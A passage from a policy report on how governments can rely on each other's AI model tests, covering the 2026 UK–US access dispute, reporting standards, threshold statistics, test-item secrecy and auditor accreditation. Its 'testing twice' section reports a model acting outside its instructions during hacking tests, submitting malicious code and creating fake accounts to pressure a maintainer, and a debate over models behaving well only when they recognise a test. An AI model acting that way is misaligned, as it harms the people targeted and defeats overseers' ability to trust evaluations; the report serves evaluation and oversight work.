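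Shaffer and Pollack's argument would lead us to expect a softer text to appear soon after a firmer one and draw in governments and companies that had stayed away, roughly as happened here. The episode can also be read more favourably. France, Japan and the UK, which were missing from the September call, signed in Paris, as did several leading developers, and the Paris text adds the commitment to standards that national authorities recognise. Neither text is law, so the episode shows only how the wording changed as the signatories changed.

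In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting. They argued that voluntary industry commitments were not enough on their own, but they also asked organisations that develop or test models with hacking abilities to adopt strict containment standards immediately, while governments work towards formal oversight, as Reuters reports. Bengio had earlier chaired one of the working groups that wrote the safety chapter of the EU code, a voluntary text that supports a binding law.

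Days before the letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Existing law, like pledges, can therefore be used to argue against new law.

The US federal government has chosen pledges over law, and its June order rejects mandatory licensing, as GCSP notes. Showing that the pledges are delaying legislation would require evidence that Congress would otherwise have acted. A government that opposes licensing might have blocked a law even without the pledges. Illinois offers slight evidence against a delay, since it enacted its audit law in July 2026, a month after the voluntary federal order. The bill was probably well advanced by then, so this shows only that the order did not stop it.

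The EU followed a third sequence, in which the legislature passed a general law and experts then wrote the voluntary details. Europe has the most specific evaluation text in force because developers already had a legal duty and wanted to know how to meet it. Similarly, drug companies followed shared guidelines on how to satisfy regulators they could not avoid.

Abbott and Snidal's account seems to fit testing methods better, and Shaffer and Pollack's to fit release decisions better. The US supplied the basis for the Network's guide while rejecting licensing at home. Governments have much more at stake in whether a failed test should stop a product made by one of their own companies than in how the test is run. No joint text has addressed that question, so there is no record yet of a soft text either preparing the way for a rule on it or obstructing one.

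The first Illinois audits in 2028 should provide better evidence. If the auditors use shared criteria and regulators elsewhere accept their reports, voluntary methods will have entered law without a treaty. Lawmakers in other states could instead drop audit requirements because companies already hire auditors under the accord, in which case the pledges would have replaced legal requirements.

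## Whether one country can rely on another's tests of an AI model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models with developers' permission, and in September 2026 it lost access to some models for several weeks. A government without access can use another country's test results or go without results for those models.

### The access dispute of September and October 2026

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and offered it only to approved American organisations. It had not submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). AISI tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, that same week. In June the American government had temporarily banned foreign users from two earlier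 Anthropic models, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems inconsistent with AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished testing the model.

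The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British test after the American review would therefore have come too late to affect their release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the reversal covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The administration, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the White House had ordered the companies to withhold their models or only asked them to.

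British access to American models therefore depends on the consent of both the developer and the White House, and AISI cannot compel either. The British medicines regulator has much more leverage when it uses a foreign review, because a company that withholds the review cannot use that route to the market.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. But the act does not bind the US government. If American export controls forbade the access that European law required, the developer would have to break one of the laws or keep the model out of Europe.

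American agencies could have offered Britain their results instead of the models. But the federal framework uses a classified benchmark for hacking ability, so British officials might have received a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

### What a second country needs to know

Canada's AI safety institute gives the fullest account of what a useful test report contains in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED). The institute asks evaluators to state the test's purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. It recommends disclosing as much as possible by default, except for material that is dangerous or easily spoiled by disclosure.

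A summary by METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, shows how much an evaluator can disclose in a few paragraphs. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 through its API, the connection that ordinary software uses, and received some information from Anthropic. It published its observations on 9 November, but they date from 23 September. METR worked under an unpaid agreement. It wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit, and approved the final version.

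METR said it had since published a broader assessment based on much more internal information, in which it calls the tested snapshot "Model 3 Early". A foreign official could learn from this that the access was limited and the evidence several weeks old, but would still have to ask Anthropic whether the model had changed between that snapshot and the release.

| What the second country needs | What existing practice supplies | What is missing |
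|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and safeguards | ISED asks for the version, settings and system prompt | Proof that the tested snapshot matches the released product |
| Depth of access | Some evaluators, such as METR, describe theirs | A common scale, so that readers can compare reports |
| Elicitation effort | The Network's guide asks for a record of each change, the reason for it and its effect | A minimum effort |
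| Scoring | The guide asks for the same criteria and graders for every model; ISED asks for the judge model's version and prompt, or the graders' instructions | An agreement between institutes to use the same criteria |
| Uncertainty | ISED wants confidence intervals in almost all evaluations | An agreed level of precision |
| Decision threshold | Developers set their own; the guide leaves out the interpretation of results | A threshold that governments share |
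| Permission to share secret test items | ISED would allow secure transfer to trusted bodies, including Network members | A standing agreement on who may receive what |

A test of an AI model without its safeguards can't replace a test with them, or vice versa. When AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, it used the model without the cyber safeguards that protect Anthropic's general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Such a test helps a government that wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen model, but a government that wants to know whether the public product is safe needs a test with the safeguards on.

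A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the file that contains a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the file could then check that it was the one the testers used. But testers who can access the model only through its API cannot compute the fingerprint, and the fingerprint would not cover the filters, instructions and hosting around the model.

A tester's access to a model affects what a test can detect. A tester who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer can measure its ability with fewer repeated runs than one who sees only the answers. A tester who can also train the model further can check whether it is able to do the tasks it refuses. If one institute could only send questions and read answers, and found nothing alarming, a second country should not treat that result as equivalent to one from testers with all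 three kinds of access.

Templates would make these details easier to compare. The Canadian institute expects evaluators to use them more and cites one from the American testing centre, but warns that a rigid template could encourage developers to game it.

### Two institutes and one threshold

Suppose that the AI institutes of Arland and Belmark, the invented countries in the earlier drug example, each measure the same model's hacking ability on 100 independent tasks. Arland records a success rate of 40% and Belmark 52%. Both governments require extra safeguards for any model that scores 45% or more, so the developer can release the model without them in Arland but not in Belmark.

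The standard error of the gap between the two scores is

√(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.52 × 0.48/100) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points. The gap of 12 points is only about 1.7 times as large, so chance could explain it. The picture changes if both institutes use 400 tasks and get the same percentages.

| | 100 tasks each | 400 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 7 points | 3.5 points |
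| Chance of a gap this large if the model's true success rate is the same in both tests | About 9% | Less than 0.1% |
| 95% interval for Arland's score | 30.4–49.6% | 35.2–44.8% |
| 95% interval for Belmark's score | 42.2–61.8% | 47.1–56.9% |

With 100 tasks, both intervals include the 45% threshold, so neither institute can tell which side the model is on. With 400 tasks, both institutes can be fairly confident, but they still disagree. Chance is no longer a good explanation, so they probably measured different things. Belmark may have given the model better tools or used prompts that were harder to refuse, or the developer may have updated the model between the two tests. The larger test doesn't make the verdicts match, but it gives officials a reason to compare methods.

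Two institutes using identical methods will sometimes disagree by chance. If the threshold is a 45% success rate and the model's true rate is 50%, their results will fall on opposite sides of the threshold about 23% of the time with 100 tasks each, and about 4% of the time with 400. If the true rate is exactly 45%, they will disagree about half the time, however many tasks they use.

Even without setting the threshold, a joint text could reduce these accidents by specifying what officials should do with a borderline score. A cautious rule would require safeguards whenever the upper end of the 95% interval reaches the threshold. If Arland and Belmark each used 100 tasks, both would require safeguards under this rule. The rule would also produce false alarms. A model with a true rate of 38% would trigger the safeguards about 70% of the time on a test of 100 tasks, but only about 19% of the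 time on a test of 400, which would give developers a reason to want larger tests.

### Sharing test items without spoiling them

Arland could settle the disagreement fastest by sending Belmark its test tasks, but some tasks are dangerous to share. A set of questions about making a weapon may reveal how to make it. Other tasks are harmless but stop being a useful test of a model once its developer has trained it on them.

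The Canadian institute proposes selective disclosure, with different detail for different audiences. The public would get enough to understand the result. Governments, designated evaluation networks and oversight bodies could see more under suitable controls, and the developer might need the full findings to fix any weaknesses. Evaluators could publish how they built and validated a dangerous dataset, perhaps with a few artificial examples, but withhold the real questions. They would share successful ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules only with trusted parties.

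For harmless questions, the institute proposes keeping part of the question set private. Testers can then compare a model's scores on the public and private parts to see whether it has memorised answers. The institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of the questions, because developers can also use published ones to generate similar training material. It suggests that impartial bodies, such as the Network's members, hold the private sets.

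The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from an association of large AI developers, sorts information into what companies can tell the public, what they should give only to trusted experts, and what they should keep private. Under this approach, companies start from caution and share information more widely only when they are highly confident that this is safe. The Canadian institute starts from openness and looks for exceptions. An evaluator following the Canadian approach could therefore publish details that one following the Forum's would withhold.

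Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, applies the same idea to governments. She argues that the British and American institutes, whose countries host frontier developers, have an interest in sharing some categories of information with the Network, withholding others, and deciding the rest case by case. If the two governments settled the categories before a dispute, this would be more predictable than the arrangements of autumn 2026.

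Testers also need protection from the developer. When an institute runs secret questions through a company's API, the questions pass through the company's computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) concludes that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. If ten countries each run the same secret test this way, they expose the questions ten times instead of once, which is a good argument for relying on one country's result.

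Belmark's officials would still want to check the result. Companies sometimes let a few auditors read sensitive documents on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Arland's institute could similarly let visiting officials read the questions and a sample of graded answers without taking copies home. If the tests were classified, only close allies could have this access. Britain and the US already share intelligence, so British officials could probably see more of an American benchmark than Kenyan officials could.

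### Proposals for accepting results in advance

Checking every result separately is slow, so several proposals would have countries check the testers beforehand. If each of the Network's ten members assessed every other member, that would take 90 assessments, or 30 a year if each were repeated every three years. An eleventh member would add 20 assessments to the total. By comparison, the FDA had only 28 inspectorates to assess for its inspection agreement with the EU.

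Less ambitious arrangements would need fewer assessments. If only three members produced results that the others wanted to use, 27 assessments would be enough. If one joint team assessed each member against a common list, ten would be enough for all ten members, and each government could decide whether to accept the team's report. The FDA and the European inspectorates already had such a list. The Network's guide cannot yet serve as one because it sets no minimum effort.

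*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that governments create an international AI organisation to certify jurisdictions, not companies or models. The organisation would check whether a country's oversight met international standards, much as the UN's aviation body does for air safety. Certified countries could refuse imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified ones, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

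Certification would give Belmark a reason to accept Arland's results without examining each test. It would also give countries a strong commercial reason to regulate, which joint principles don't. But it assumes that governments agree on what good oversight is and are willing to punish each other through trade. The US, where most leading developers are based, would be the most important country to certify, but it rejects mandatory licensing. Any such scheme would need common international safety standards first. Butcher reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to use his country's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue them.

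*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on private auditors and proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can comment mainly on a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. It calls for the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. An audit at level 4 could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

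A foreign government could use the levels as a common scale for access. Belmark might accept a level 2 audit of a new model from abroad but repeat a level 1 audit itself. Belmark could not judge from the level alone whether the model was safe enough, because a very thorough audit can show that a model is very dangerous.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the conditions on which a conclusion depends, such as the model version and its filters, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when one of them changes. They warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. A country that relied on another's result would therefore need prompt notice of every lapse. Medicines regulators have a similar problem when a manufacturer changes an approved drug, though drugs change far less often than chatbots.

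Shared accreditation would spare countries from each vetting the same auditors. Ten countries vetting eight auditors separately would carry out 80 checks, while a common scheme would need only eight. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates, with endorsements for specialities, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an accreditation. A government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards. They model the nonprofit on the body that oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US.

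If each country created its own oversight body, the bodies would have to assess one another, which could recreate the problem of 90 assessments. If one international body did the work, every government would have to accept its standards. The six companies in the American accord are due to hire their auditors by the end of December 2026, before any accreditation scheme exists. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Foreign officials would need to see those terms before relying on the audit.

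### The case for testing twice

A country that relies on another's tests saves the effort of repeating them, but may miss mistakes that a second check would find. In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that models had acted outside their instructions during its hacking tests. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations, though nobody suffered real harm. It could do so because AISI had deliberately left the internet connected. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

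AISI and Anthropic analysed the incident separately, and both published their conclusions on 23 October. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The difference matters to a government deciding whether to allow a new model, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may behave badly in ordinary use. A country that relied on only one analysis would not have known the question was open. However, Anthropic studied AISI's records of the nine runs, so its analysis could catch errors of interpretation more easily than errors in the test itself.

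The benefit of a second test depends on how different it is from the first. If each of two institutes has a 20% chance of missing a serious danger, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. Institutes that use the same questions, software and prompts tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both will miss the danger

0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%

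of the time, three times as often. Joint testing methods therefore have a cost. They make two countries' results easier to compare, but they also make it likelier that both countries will overlook the same thing. The Network could limit this by standardising reports more strictly than questions and prompts, so that members would describe their work in the same way while looking for danger in different ways.

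Governments also have information that foreign testers don't. UK AISI argues that state evaluators can draw on national security information when they test, and that repeated testing lets governments track changes in capabilities and safeguards. An institute that never tests may lose the skill to judge others' tests, a risk that smaller medicines agencies face when they share reviews.

Repeating every test in full for every model and risk would be wasteful. A country could rerun part of a test instead, but a small sample would reveal only large errors. If Arland reports 52% on 400 tasks and Belmark reruns 40 of them, Belmark's score has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points. The rerun would probably expose a broken test environment, but not a gap like the one that put the two countries on opposite sides of the threshold.

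Countries would get more from duplicate tests if they ran them only when a score is close to a threshold or when a missed warning could kill many people. If a model scores far below any level of concern on a general knowledge test, Belmark could safely use Arland's result, provided that Arland's testers had documented a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance.
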